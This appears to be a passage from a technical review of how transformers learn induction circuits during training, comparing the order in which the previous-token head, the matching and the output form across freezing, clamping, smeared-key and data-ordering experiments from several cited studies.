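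The size of a late change doesn't show whether it matters, either. In the image network, changes of about 15 degrees in the weights accounted for 9.5 points of accuracy. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares middle-layer activations across training, reports that BLOOM-1B's accuracy on grammatical agreement levelled off after 55 billion tokens, while its activations kept shifting slightly until 341 billion with no visible gain. Telling these cases apart requires an intervention, such as freezing the layer and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

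For a circuit, averaging over a layer hides even more. If a layer has 12 heads that contribute equally many directions, and one head's output changes completely while the others stay the same, the layer's average similarity is still about 0.92. Raghu and colleagues' measure could also miss the kind of reshaping that the staged account predicts. Suppose a previous-token head keeps recording the same preceding token but writes it in different directions, to match what an induction head reads. The old and new outputs are then linear transformations of each other, so the measure treats them as the same.

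## Which part of an induction circuit is learned first?

Several groups have trained models small enough to track each weight in an induction circuit, because measurements of whole layers can't show the order in which a single circuit's parts form. The relevant parts are the previous-token head's attention, the induction head's matching and the induction head's output.

The staged account predicts that the previous-token head forms first. The best evidence for the opposite order comes from *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023), where the model learns the output first, then the matching, and the previous-token pattern last.

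### An experiment with trigger tokens

Bietti and colleagues generated sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters followed one another with the frequencies found in a sample of Shakespeare. A few characters in each sequence were triggers, and the same output character followed a given trigger every time it appeared in that sequence. The outputs changed between sequences, so the trigger "k" might always be followed by "m" in one sequence and by "e" in the next. A model can store the ordinary frequencies in its weights, but it has to find a trigger's output in the context.

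An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and with 95% accuracy when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

To follow each weight matrix separately, they froze most of the model at its random starting values, including all the embeddings, the value matrices of both layers and the first layer's output matrix. They also merged each layer's query and key matrices into one. Apart from a feed-forward matrix that could learn the ordinary frequencies, only three matrices could still change. In an ideal induction circuit they would be

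$$W_K^1 = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_k e_k\,(P e_k)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_k u_k\,(V e_k)^\top .$$

$p_t$ is the vector for position $t$, $e_k$ is the embedding of character $k$, and $u_k$ is the vector that raises the probability of $k$ in the output. $P$ is the first layer's copying matrix, as before, and $V$ is the second layer's value matrix. $W_K^1$ makes each position attend to the one before it. $W_K^2$ matches a character with the copy of it that the first layer wrote. $W_O^2$ turns the attended character into a prediction of that character.

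Each sum stores a list of pairs. Random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.09, so multiplying the matrix by one member of a pair gives roughly the other. Bietti and colleagues' recall probe tests every pair this way and measures how often the correct partner scores highest. The probe can detect that a matrix has learned its pairs before the whole circuit works, which attention patterns and ablations would not reveal.

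Because $P$ is frozen, the previous-token head can learn where to attend but not what form to copy the token in. The experiment therefore tests the order of learning but not the reshaping of the copied information that the staged account describes.

### What the freezing runs found

For the main test, they removed the feed-forward matrix and computed the loss only on the outputs that an induction circuit can predict perfectly, which are those after the second and later occurrences of a trigger. They then froze some of the three matrices for the first 300 training steps and trained the others.

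The output matrix learned its pairs before the attention matrices learned anything, and it did so even when both attention matrices stayed at their random values.

An induction head can start learning to copy tokens before it learns where to attend. Random attention weights are nearly uniform, so the head outputs an average of all the tokens in the context, without their order. The correct output is always one of those tokens. If there are 1,000 possible tokens and the context has 50, a randomly chosen token appears in about 5% of contexts, while the correct output appears in all of them. Over many sequences, the presence of "m" in the context therefore correlates with "m" being the answer, and gradient descent strengthens the link from one to the other. The prediction in any one sequence remains poor because the other tokens in the context get about as much support.

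This corresponds to the term $b$ in the crude model at the start, which is how useful the downstream part is on its own. It also resembles Tian's account, in which output weights first learn from nearly random features.

The evidence on the two attention matrices is less direct. Learning the second layer's matching with the first layer's attention frozen was easier than learning the first layer's attention with the matching frozen. Training both together seemed to work better than training either alone, and Bietti and colleagues suggest this may come from the kind of feedback that Allen-Zhu and Li describe. These runs show which matrix depends more on the other, but the order in ordinary training has to be inferred from that.

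When all the matrices were trained together on all the characters, the model learned the ordinary frequencies first. The output matrix's recall also rose early, but this had little effect on the trigger predictions, and the full mechanism took longer to form. Recall curves were similar in a more realistic model with trained embeddings, layer normalisation and a nonlinear MLP.

The training data affected which matrix delayed the rest. Using few triggers, or only rare ones, seemed to slow learning of the output matrix, because fewer positions in the data provided a training signal for it. Varying the triggers seemed to slow learning of the attention matrices, because the second layer then had to learn to match many more characters.

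### Three gradient steps, from the output backwards

Bietti and colleagues also show that one gradient step on each of the three matrices can build the circuit. They assume one trigger per sequence, characters drawn uniformly from a large vocabulary, and a loss that counts only the prediction after the trigger's second occurrence. All three matrices start at zero.

1. *The output matrix.* With uniform attention, the average context differs between possible answers mainly in that it contains the answer. A step on $W_O^2$ therefore links each token in the context to the prediction of that token. The model's predictions are still close to random.
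2. *The second layer's matching.* The first layer still attends uniformly, so each position holds an average of all the tokens up to it. Suppose the context has 50 tokens, the trigger first occurs at position 24 and its output is at 25. The trigger makes up 4% of the average at position 25. It is absent from the first 23 positions and more diluted at most of the later ones, and makes up about 1.6% on average over the whole context. The correct output is thus at a position with an unusually strong trace of the trigger. Since the output matrix already favours that token, a step on $W_K^2$ makes the head attend to positions that contain a trace of the current token.
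3. *The first layer's attention.* The second layer now attends to every position from the trigger onwards, because all of them contain some trace of it. The loss would fall if the trace were stronger at the position right after the trigger. A step on $W_K^1$ therefore makes each position attend to the one before it.

The third step changes the attention from position $t$ to position $t-1$ by an amount roughly proportional to

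$$\frac{\mu\,\nu}{t}\;\Pr(\text{trigger at } t-1),$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the links in the output matrix and $\nu$ the strength of the matching. If either is zero, the first layer gets no push towards the previous token. The whole signal is pre-cached gradient.

The factor $1/t$ arises because uniform attention gives the previous token less weight as the context grows. If a trigger is equally likely before either position, the push at position 200 is a twentieth of the push at position 10. In the freezing runs, too, the first layer learned the previous-token pattern much faster at the first 64 positions than at later ones. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to a trigger's first occurrence usually being early in the sequence.

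The theorem imposes its order by updating one matrix at a time, but the formulas also give a reason for that order. When training starts from exactly zero in this setup, only the output matrix has a gradient at first. The matching weights get a gradient once the output matrix is nonzero, and the first layer gets one once the output matrix and the matching weights are both nonzero.

The second step also shows how a downstream part can learn to use an upstream part's output before that part has formed. The untrained first layer already supplies a diluted version of what a previous-token head would write, because a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The random copying matrix $P$ keeps the copied tokens distinct from the originals. So the second layer has something to match from the start of training.

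### The order under joint training

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a similar order without training the matrices one at a time. In its task, the model sees $N$ pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The model has to output that item's label, and only this answer counts towards the loss. The analysis uses a disentangled transformer with no value matrices, in which each head's output occupies its own dimensions instead of being added to the rest of the residual stream.

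With vectors of dimension $D$, this model has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when $D = 32$. But if all the weights start at zero, training moves them in only 19 independent directions. The proof uses the fact that rotating all the item vectors in the same way doesn't change the distribution of the data, so it can't change the average gradient either. The only matrices that stay the same under every rotation are multiples of the identity, which reduces each block of weights to one or two numbers. Three of the 19 numbers belong to the first layer, twelve to the second and four to the output.

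Only three of them grew large in training, and together they form an induction circuit:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it;
- $\beta$ makes the repeated item attend to the label that holds a copy of it;
- $\gamma$ turns the attended label into the model's answer.

A model in which only these three could change learned slightly faster than the full model, so the other 16 weren't helping.

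The main theorem covers joint gradient flow on the three parameters when the inputs are perpendicular and the query is about the last pair. A parameter counts as having emerged when it reaches ½. The parameters always emerge in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. The time for $\gamma$ to emerge grows in proportion to $N$, the number of pairs, and the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow in proportion to $N^2$.

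The reasons are similar to those for Bietti and colleagues' three steps. The average of everything in the context contains the right label, so $\gamma$ is useful from the start. The uniform first layer leaves a weak trace of each item at its label, which lets $\beta$ grow, but slowly. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are large, $\alpha$ receives a strong gradient.

### How much depends on the threshold

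The threshold of ½ affects what the theorem means by "first". In the paper's equations, the rates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are related by

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \frac{(2N-2)\,\beta}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\;\frac{d\beta}{dt},$$

and integrating from zero gives

$$\alpha + \frac{e^{\alpha}-1}{2N-2} = \frac{\beta^2}{2} .$$

In a long context, $\alpha$ is therefore about half the square of $\beta$ for most of training. When $\beta$ is ½, $\alpha$ is about ⅛. Because $\alpha$ grows with the square of $\beta$, it eventually overtakes $\beta$. With 16 pairs, this happens when both are about 2.25. If an attention parameter counted as learned only when it reached 3, $\alpha$ would therefore be learned before $\beta$, reversing their order.

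Neither threshold corresponds to a visible attention pattern. With 16 pairs and $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the first-layer head at the last label gives the right item only about 5% of its attention, up from 3% at the start. Integrating the three equations for 16 pairs gives roughly these times.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| $\gamma$ reaches ½ | 11 |
| $\beta$ reaches ½ | 260 |
| $\alpha$ reaches ½ | 450 |
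| First-layer head puts half its attention on the right item | 620 |
| Second-layer head puts half its attention on the right label | 630 |

The second-layer head is still at 12% when the first-layer head reaches half, and the first-layer head is at 81% by the time the second-layer head reaches half. In the same run, then, the second-layer head forms first if we measure weights, but the first-layer head forms first if we measure attention patterns, as most studies of language models do to date their heads. The second-layer head's weights grow earlier, but it can't attend sharply until the first-layer head has given it something clear to match.

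The two patterns also sharpen within the last few percent of the wait, so the checkpoints in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* could easily have been too far apart to show a gap like this one. The attention patterns displayed in that study are also averages over all nine heads in a layer, which would hide any single head that formed its pattern early.

### Analyses that train the first layer earlier

Two proofs from 2024 put the first layer's attention before the second's. Both get this order from their training procedure.

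*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The parent positions are the same in every sequence, but the rule for how a token depends on its parent is new each time. The last token is random, and the model has to predict what would follow it. If every token's parent is the one just before it, the solution is an induction circuit that averages over all earlier occurrences of the last token.

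"How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent" proves that the first layer learns to attend from each token to its parent, the earlier token it depends on. The gradient on that attention reflects how much information two positions share, and a token can't share more information with its grandparent than with its parent. The proof measures shared information with a form of mutual information based on the chi-squared distance. In a chain of two symbols where each token repeats the previous one 90% of the time, this measure is 0.64 for neighbouring tokens and 0.41 for tokens two steps apart, so the gradient is largest for attention to the parent.

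Nichani and colleagues' proof explains how the first layer finds the right position, but not whether it would do so before the second layer learns to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes the proof as relying on a staged training algorithm. Nichani and colleagues also trained small models with gradient descent and found the predicted structure in the final weights, but those weights don't show which layer learned first.

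Only the prediction at the end of the sequence counts toward the loss, so all the gradient that trains the first layer's attention at earlier positions passes back through the second layer. The second layer's weights therefore can't all be zero while the first layer learns. The first layer does come first in the proof, but not for the reason given in the staged account.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, extended the analysis to tokens with several parents. In their model, the first-layer heads copy tokens from a window of recent positions, a feed-forward layer selects the informative ones, and the second attention layer attends to earlier positions where the selected tokens match. Chen and colleagues train only the feed-forward layer, then only the first layer's attention, and finally a single number that sets how sharply the second layer attends.

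Chen and colleagues say they chose the three stages mainly to make the analysis easier, and that training everything together converged similarly in their experiments. But the parts could have been learned in a different order even if the final models were similar.

Their starting conditions leave little for either attention layer to learn. Each first-layer head must start out favoring its own position in the window, which they describe as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads. But the condition as stated implies that at least 98% of the head's attention is on that position before training starts, for any data and any window of two or more positions. The second layer compares the selected tokens directly and outputs the attended token unchanged, so it starts with the right matching and the right output, the two parts that Bietti and colleagues' model had to learn first.

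Recent evidence suggests that training in phases can also change the result. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) compares several phased plans with joint gradient descent on a task that requires attention to two target symbols. Under joint training, two of the model's four heads came close to the ideal preference for the target symbols, and together they covered both. Under a three-phase plan, one head came close, while the second reached an average preference of only about 0.4 and varied widely between runs. In many of those runs, the second symbol got little more attention than the irrelevant ones. Training only the attention gave a similarly weak second head. A proof about phased training may therefore describe a different outcome from joint training, as well as a different order of learning.

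### Longer chains form from the bottom up

The induction circuit performs only one retrieval step. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, a model has to chain several together. If the context contains the pairs C D, B C and A B, followed by A, the model has to go from A to B, then to C, then to D.

The models learned to follow the chain only when the loss rewarded the intermediate steps. The study trained 64 models with one to eight layers to output every token in the chain, and another 64 to output only the last. None of the models trained to output only the last token learned even a three-step chain. Every model trained to output all the tokens learned the steps in order. The same kind of intermediate reward made staircase functions learnable in Abbe and colleagues' work.

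The 24-layer model from the first section follows the same pattern. Its induction circuit changed slightly as later heads began to reuse it. The last head, in layer 24, formed much later than the one in layer 23, possibly because it needed larger changes to what was already there. The study doesn't measure these changes, so they are only weak evidence of the reshaping described in the staged account.

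This bottom-up order fits with the backward order inside a single induction circuit. Each finished retrieval step lowers the loss by itself, so it can form before the step that depends on it. A previous-token head inside the first step did not lower the loss by itself, because the loss was computed only on the retrieved tokens.

An ablation in the same study suggests how a later head might work with a poor version of that first part. In three 12-layer models, the first useful head connected the two tokens of each pair. Replacing its attention with uniform attention raised the error from below 0.05 to between 0.05 and 0.1. Doing the same to any other useful path raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89. The study concludes that the first head contributes to the output indirectly, by supplying information to later layers. However, later heads depended on that information, so removing it should still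 have raised the error substantially. Perhaps uniform attention passed on a trace of the information that was enough for later heads to find a match, as it does at the start of training in the two-layer models.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the setups. "Direct use" means a way for the previous-token pattern to lower the loss without the second layer's matching.

| Study | Order | Where the order comes from | Frozen or built in | Loss covers | Direct use |
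|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues, freezing runs | output, matching, first-layer attention | which matrices learn while others are frozen | embeddings, values, first layer's copying | repeated triggers | none |
| Bietti and colleagues, all characters | ordinary frequencies and output, then the full circuit | joint training | the same | every character | almost none |
| Bietti and colleagues, theorem | output, matching, first-layer attention | imposed | the same | second occurrence of one trigger | none |
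| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | output, matching, first-layer attention | joint training | values; 16 of 19 parameters | final answer | none |
| Nichani and colleagues | first-layer attention, then second layer | imposed | separate dimensions for each head's output | final token | none |
| Chen and colleagues | feed-forward, first-layer attention, second-layer attention | imposed | matching, output, most of the first layer's pattern | final token | none |
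| *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads* | one induction circuit, then later heads | joint training | nothing frozen | every token in the chain | none |

The results conflict less than they appear to. The second layer's weights are learned first when that layer has to learn its own output and matching, and the parts can affect each other during training. The first layer's attention is learned first only in the two proofs where it is trained separately.

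The last column is a bigger problem for applying these results to language models. The staged account assumes that a previous-token head is useful before later components use its output, but that isn't true in any of these setups. Computing the loss on every character doesn't change this in Bietti and colleagues' data, because each ordinary character there depends only on the one before it. A model that already has the current character therefore gains almost nothing from the previous one. The crude model predicts that the downstream part starts first in this case, because $a$ is zero or close to it and $b$ is not.

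The order is sensitive to whether attending to the previous token also helps with some other prediction. We can represent this in the three-parameter model with 16 pairs by adding a constant push on $\alpha$. A push of 0.002, about 3% of the initial push on $\gamma$, is enough for $\alpha$ to reach ½ before $\beta$. The push needed shrinks with the square of the context length, because $\beta$ takes longer to grow in a longer context.

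In ordinary text, the previous token helps with many predictions, so the direct push on a previous-token head could well be larger than this. The output half of the induction head would still be useful early. In 2024, Edelman and colleagues found that transformers trained on random Markov chains first predicted from how often each token had occurred in the context, and only later from which token had followed which. Predicting from token frequency needs only uniform attention and a working output matrix. So in a language model, the previous-token pattern and the induction head's output could both start to form early, for separate reasons, and the matching between them could form last.

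## What happens when one part is supplied or withheld during training?

The order in which parts form is only correlational evidence that the later part needed the earlier one. A model can learn two unrelated tasks one after the other because one is more common in the training data. Ablating the previous-token head in the finished model shows that the circuit needs the head to run, but not whether the head helped the induction head form during training.

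An intervention during training changes one part of the circuit but keeps the same starting weights and data. If another part then forms at a different time, or never forms, the change is the cause. Researchers have supplied a part from the first step, penalised a part so that it couldn't form, and reordered the training data so that a part formed sooner.

However, faster learning is weak evidence for the staged account, because supplying any necessary part speeds up learning, whether that part normally forms early or late, as in the two-factor model. Showing that the early part enables the later one requires a further comparison, such as between a good and a bad version of the supplied part.

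### Clamping the induction circuit

The most detailed experiments of this kind are in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024). Each sequence shows a picture with a label, a second picture with a different label, and then one of the two pictures again, and the model has to give the repeated picture's label. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0. The pictures are handwritten characters from 50 classes, and a frozen image network turns them into vectors. The labels come from a set of five and are random in every sequence, so the model has to find the answer in the context. Only the final answer counts towards the loss.

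The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Its loss soon reached 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and stayed there for a long time while the model split its prediction evenly between the two labels in the context. The loss then dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The trained model also handled image classes and pairs of labels that it had never seen in training.

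Singh and colleagues divide the circuit into five steps.

1. A first-layer head attends from each label to the picture before it.
2. The head copies that picture's vector into the stream at the label.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the stream.
4. It matches the repeated picture with the copy, and so attends to the right label.
5. It copies that label to the output.

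To clamp a step, they compute its correct result by hand and insert it in every forward pass from the start of training.

The researchers work with activations because fixing trained weights proved misleading. In one test, they took the first layers of three trained networks that had started from different random weights, and trained a new second layer on each. Learning was much faster when the new layer had the same starting weights as the second layer originally trained with that first layer. All three first layers did steps 1 and 2, but they seem to have written the copy in different directions.

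This side result may matter more for the staged account than the main results do. In this task, the first layer gets a training signal at the label positions only through the second layer. A likely explanation is that the second layer's random starting weights already read some directions better than others, and the gradient passing back through them turned the first layer's output towards those directions. That would be the reshaping that the staged account predicts. But the label vectors had been trained alongside the first layer, so some of the speed-up could come from easier copying in step 5.

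### What each clamp did to the loss

For the main runs, Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head, which can learn the task by itself.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all five steps | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one first-layer head | steps 2 to 5 | much the same |
| Whole first-layer computation | steps 3 to 5 | sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
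| Copying of the label | steps 1, 2 and 4, reading of queries and keys | short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | step 4, reading of queries and keys | close to a smooth exponential |
| Whole match, so that the head attends to the right label | step 5, reading of values | smooth exponential, no plateau |

The result in the second row is surprising if the other parts of the circuit can't form until the previous-token pattern does. The short sequences may explain it. With uniform attention in the first layer, the first label gives half of its attention to the picture before it, and the second label gives a quarter to each picture. Whichever picture is repeated, the right label therefore holds a stronger trace of it than the wrong label does, by a quarter of the full amount. A perfect previous-token pattern raises that difference to the full amount.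 In a context of hundreds of tokens, the trace before training would be far weaker, and supplying the pattern might help much more.

Clamping all eight first-layer heads to the previous-token pattern slowed learning severely. Five of those heads normally end up feeding the second layer's values and helping with copying. The clamp took them away from that work, so supplying one function this way can withhold another.

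When the whole first layer is clamped, the second layer computes its queries and keys from the sequence A A 0 B A, in which each label has been replaced by the picture before it, and its values from the original sequence. In a real transformer, the residual stream holds the sum of the two, and the second layer has to learn to separate them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the clamp makes the task a bit easier by keeping the two sequences separate, so the fall from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations overstates what a previous-token head alone would contribute.

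Supplying the copying step, which belongs to the downstream head, shortened the drop more than supplying the whole first layer did. The two clamps aren't matched in difficulty, and the copying clamp also rules out the three labels that aren't in the context. Still, if a shorter drop meant that the supplied part enables the others, these runs would be at least as strong evidence for the downstream part as for the upstream one.

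### Three subcircuits

The aim of the clamping runs was to find parts whose learning curve has no plateau when everything else is in place. A plateau that remains suggests that at least two unlearned parts are still waiting for each other. On this basis Singh and colleagues infer three interacting subcircuits:

- the first layer, which attends to the previous token and copies it forward;
- the matching of queries to keys in the second layer;
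- the copying of the label from the context to the output.

Earlier work had concentrated on the first two subcircuits and treated copying as easy. There is good evidence that copying is a separate subcircuit, because adding more picture classes slowed the learning of the match but didn't affect copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but didn't affect the match. Either change delayed the drop in the full model. The evidence for the first layer is weaker. In every main run where the first layer had to be learned, at least one other subcircuit had to be learned too, so these runs don't show that the first layer would have a smooth curve by itself.

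Singh and colleagues also compared clamping with a common way of using checkpoints. They took the saved checkpoints of an ordinary run, gave the second-layer head perfect attention at each one, and measured the loss, which should isolate how well the model can copy at that point. The loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly, as if copying itself were learned abruptly. But when they clamped the attention to be perfect from the first training step, copying improved smoothly. So most of the delay in copying in the ordinary run came from the missing match, which measurements on that run alone could not have shown.

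Copying could start to improve even with a weak match, where the head gave 70% of its attention to the right label and 30% to the wrong one. As the supplied attention approached an even split, learning slowed and the usual plateau returned. Learning was smooth again when all the attention went to the wrong label, because the model learned to raise the scores of both labels in the context and then lower the score of the one the head attended to. A supplied part can thus speed up training because it is consistent, even when ordinary training on the same task wouldn't build it.

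### Early direct use of the first layer

Singh and colleagues tested something close to the staged account's first claim, that the upstream part is useful by itself. At each checkpoint, they removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output but left the second layer's activations unchanged. Early in training this raised the loss, so the first-layer heads were then improving predictions directly. In the finished model it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so by then the first layer's contribution passed almost entirely through the second.

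This broadly matches the first claim, but the early function may be largely unrelated to the later one. At the final position, a first-layer head can raise the probability of the labels in the context. The loss is 1.61 if the model uses neither label and 0.69 if it uses both. A previous-token head at that position attends only to the second label, which is correct half the time, and using that label alone brings the loss to 1.39. A head that spreads its attention over both labels does better. The ablation removes all eight heads together, so it doesn't show whether the heads that were useful early are the ones that later contribute to the match.

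It may also explain why copying in the second layer seemed to form only after the match did here, while the output weights learned first in the freezing runs of Bietti and colleagues. If first-layer heads already supply the labels in the context, copying them in a second-layer head reduces the loss less.

### Giving every key access to the previous token

Olsson and colleagues had tried a simpler intervention in 2022. They changed the architecture so that a head's key at each position is a mixture of the keys at that position and the one before it:

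$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and each head learns its own value. They called this a smeared key.

In the Zorvath example, the key at "vath" now contains part of the key for "Zor". When "Zor" appears again, its query can match that part directly and the head can copy "vath", so the induction circuit fits into a single layer.

Ordinary one-layer models don't show the sudden improvement in using context that accompanies induction heads, but they did when given smeared keys, which mix each token's key with the previous token's. Two-layer models normally show the improvement, and smeared keys made it happen earlier. Induction behaviour therefore can't develop until the model has access to the previous token.

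Smearing supplies more than a previous-token head would. The same key matrix produces both halves of the mixture, so the copied token arrives in a form that the head can already match with its query. The model doesn't have to learn the previous-token attention pattern, or how to write and read the copy in compatible directions. Smearing is therefore closer to clamping the whole first layer than to clamping only its attention pattern. The results are consistent with this, since both interventions made the drop earlier or shorter and neither eliminated it. The one-layer model improved suddenly without any upstream head, so its drop can't come from two layers that each depend on the other to develop, and matching and copying within one head are enough to produce it.

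Neither version of this experiment shows when an ordinary two-layer model would form its previous-token head, because smeared keys would make induction appear earlier whether that head normally formed first or last.

### Attention patterns and the learning of facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), a study of factual recall, includes the kind of comparison that these experiments lack. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and each attribute appears in a sentence like "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." The wording varies, and tests use sentences that the model hasn't seen for that person, so predicting "Shanghai" correctly requires knowledge of the person.

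The loss on these attribute values fell in three phases. The model first learned how common each value is. The loss then plateaued at exactly the level this knowledge allows, and finally the model learned facts about individuals. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

In the circuit that earlier studies found for such tasks, first-layer attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token. MLPs then look up information about the person there, and a late attention head carries the right attribute to the position that predicts it. Zucchet and colleagues propose that the plateau lasts until this late head learns its role. Until then, the error at "Shanghai" spreads back over many irrelevant tokens, and little of it reaches the MLPs at the name. The claim concerns pre-cached gradient, since the MLPs store facts at the name for a prediction several tokens later.

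To test it, they trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. They then trained a second model from the same starting weights, and throughout its training they replaced all its attention patterns with those one checkpoint produced on the same text. The second model could still learn everything else, including its values and MLPs.

Attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau removed the plateau. Patterns from during the plateau helped more the later they were taken, but those from steps 500 and 1,000 were significantly worse than the untrained model's. At that stage, the reference model attended mostly to words that identify the type of attribute, such as "native of", and little to the name. This helps a model learn which values are common, but it gives the MLPs at the name even less gradient than near-uniform attention does.

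None of the runs in this comparison learned attention, so they all had the same things left to learn and differed only in the content of the supplied patterns. Having fewer parts to learn can't explain why some patterns helped and others did harm, so the effect must depend on what the attention connects.

The comparison still has limits. The patching replaces the patterns in all eight layers at once, so it doesn't show which heads caused the effect, and Zucchet and colleagues ran the experiment with only one random seed. Patterns from late checkpoints also come from a model that has already learned about the people in the data, so they could carry some information about them. That would less easily explain why patterns from early checkpoints are harmful.

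The late attention route is downstream of the MLPs at the name, and it enables those MLPs to learn. This result supports the third claim of the staged account, that gradient through a later head shapes earlier layers. It provides less support for the second claim, that the later head needs an upstream part before it can form. The evidence for that claim is only observational. High first-layer attention from the last token of a name to the other parts appeared within a few hundred steps, long before the late route, possibly because it helps the model predict which sentence comes next. This attention looks like an upstream part that is useful early, independently of the rest of the circuit. The patching runs didn't withhold it separately, so it is unknown whether the rest of the circuit needed it to form first.

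### Suppressing syntactic attention

Withholding a part tests whether a later ability needs it. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT, a transformer that predicts masked words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads come to follow grammar, for example by attending from a verb to its object. This structure appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss that spanned 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

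Chen and colleagues controlled the structure with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij} .$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps are averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language tasks used to fine-tune the models.

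| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Under permanent suppression, neither the structure nor the later jump in grammar clearly appeared. Grammar seems to depend on syntactic attention in particular. Another possible explanation is that the penalty discourages every head from attending to a missing noun's verb, which would help the model guess the noun, so the grammar score might fall only because the model predicts worse in general. But the promoted model's loss was much higher than the suppressed model's, and its BLiMP score stayed at 0.74.

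Promoting the part improved the loss early on but then made the model worse. With the part suppressed throughout training, the model still scored 0.67, well above the 0.5 that guessing would give, so it found some other way to judge many of the sentences.

The effect of suppression depended on when the penalty was lifted, which complicates a simple account of prerequisites. Suppressed models had their own sudden improvement at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention. When they lifted the penalty well before that point, the syntactic structure formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, but when they lifted it well after, the structure never showed its usual sudden increase. Lifting it during the transition produced the worst models. The brief early suppression in the last row of the table gave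 a slightly better loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

An early part can therefore be necessary for a later ability and also interfere with something else, depending on when it forms. But these experiments only relate an attention structure to a behaviour. They don't identify a downstream component that uses the structure's output, so they don't show that a later part of a circuit formed by using an earlier one.

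### Ordering the data by prerequisites

Changing the order of the training data takes much less compute than supplying activations to a large model for a whole training run, and it leaves the architecture and the loss unchanged. Zucchet and colleagues found that training first on data about a small group of people, and then on data about everyone, shortened the plateau and left the model with more knowledge at the end. They expected this because attention circuits that form on data about a few people should also work for the rest.

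In *What Should Data Teach?*, a different group, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), tried to order ordinary text by the parts of an induction-like circuit. They distinguished binding, in which a position records the token before it, from matching, in which a later head finds that record. They estimated how strongly each training sequence affects the heads responsible for each part, using checkpoints of a separate 350-million-parameter model from when the parts were forming.

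The main experiment trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, from the same starting weights. One model's first 1.2 billion tokens consisted of selected sequences. The first 40% of these sequences scored highly for both binding and matching, and the remaining 60% scored highly for matching alone. The other model saw the same sequences scattered through its training. The training was otherwise identical, including the proportions of code, books and web text.

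The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, with the reduction that the selected prefix produced.

| Tokens | Ordinary order | Selected prefix | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 25.92 | 25.68 | 0.9% |
| 75 billion | 12.656 | 12.602 | 0.4% |
| 100 billion | 12.558 | 12.503 | 0.4% |

The first row comes from a pilot, in which three further pairs of runs with different starting weights gave reductions of 1.0%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The advantage lasted to 100 billion tokens and held in all six types of text. The model with the selected prefix passed the ordinary model's final perplexity at 82 billion tokens, but the ordinary model improved by less than 0.4% over the last 18 billion tokens, when the learning rate was already low. The comparison at this length also had only one run of each kind.

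It is less clear whether the gain comes from prerequisites. In the best control, models with 160 million parameters trained on the same selected set, and only the order changed. After 2.5 billion tokens, perplexity was 7.669 with the proposed order, 7.687 with the two kinds of sequence interleaved, and 7.702 with the order reversed. *What Should Data Teach?* predicts this ranking, but the differences are below half a per cent, each order had only one run, and the ranking was the opposite on web text.

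The proposed order also doesn't start with the upstream part alone, because its first stage contains both binding and matching. In another comparison, adding that stage before the matching sequences improved a measure of matching from 0.296 to 0.307, averaged over the first 1.2 billion tokens, but the average loss worsened slightly, from 4.822 to 4.830.

Choosing sequences based on the forming circuit made more difference than their order did. Perplexity at 1.2 billion tokens was 2.6% lower when the scores came from a checkpoint at which matching was forming than when they came from the finished circuit. The examples that help build a part apparently differ somewhat from those that affect it most once it exists.

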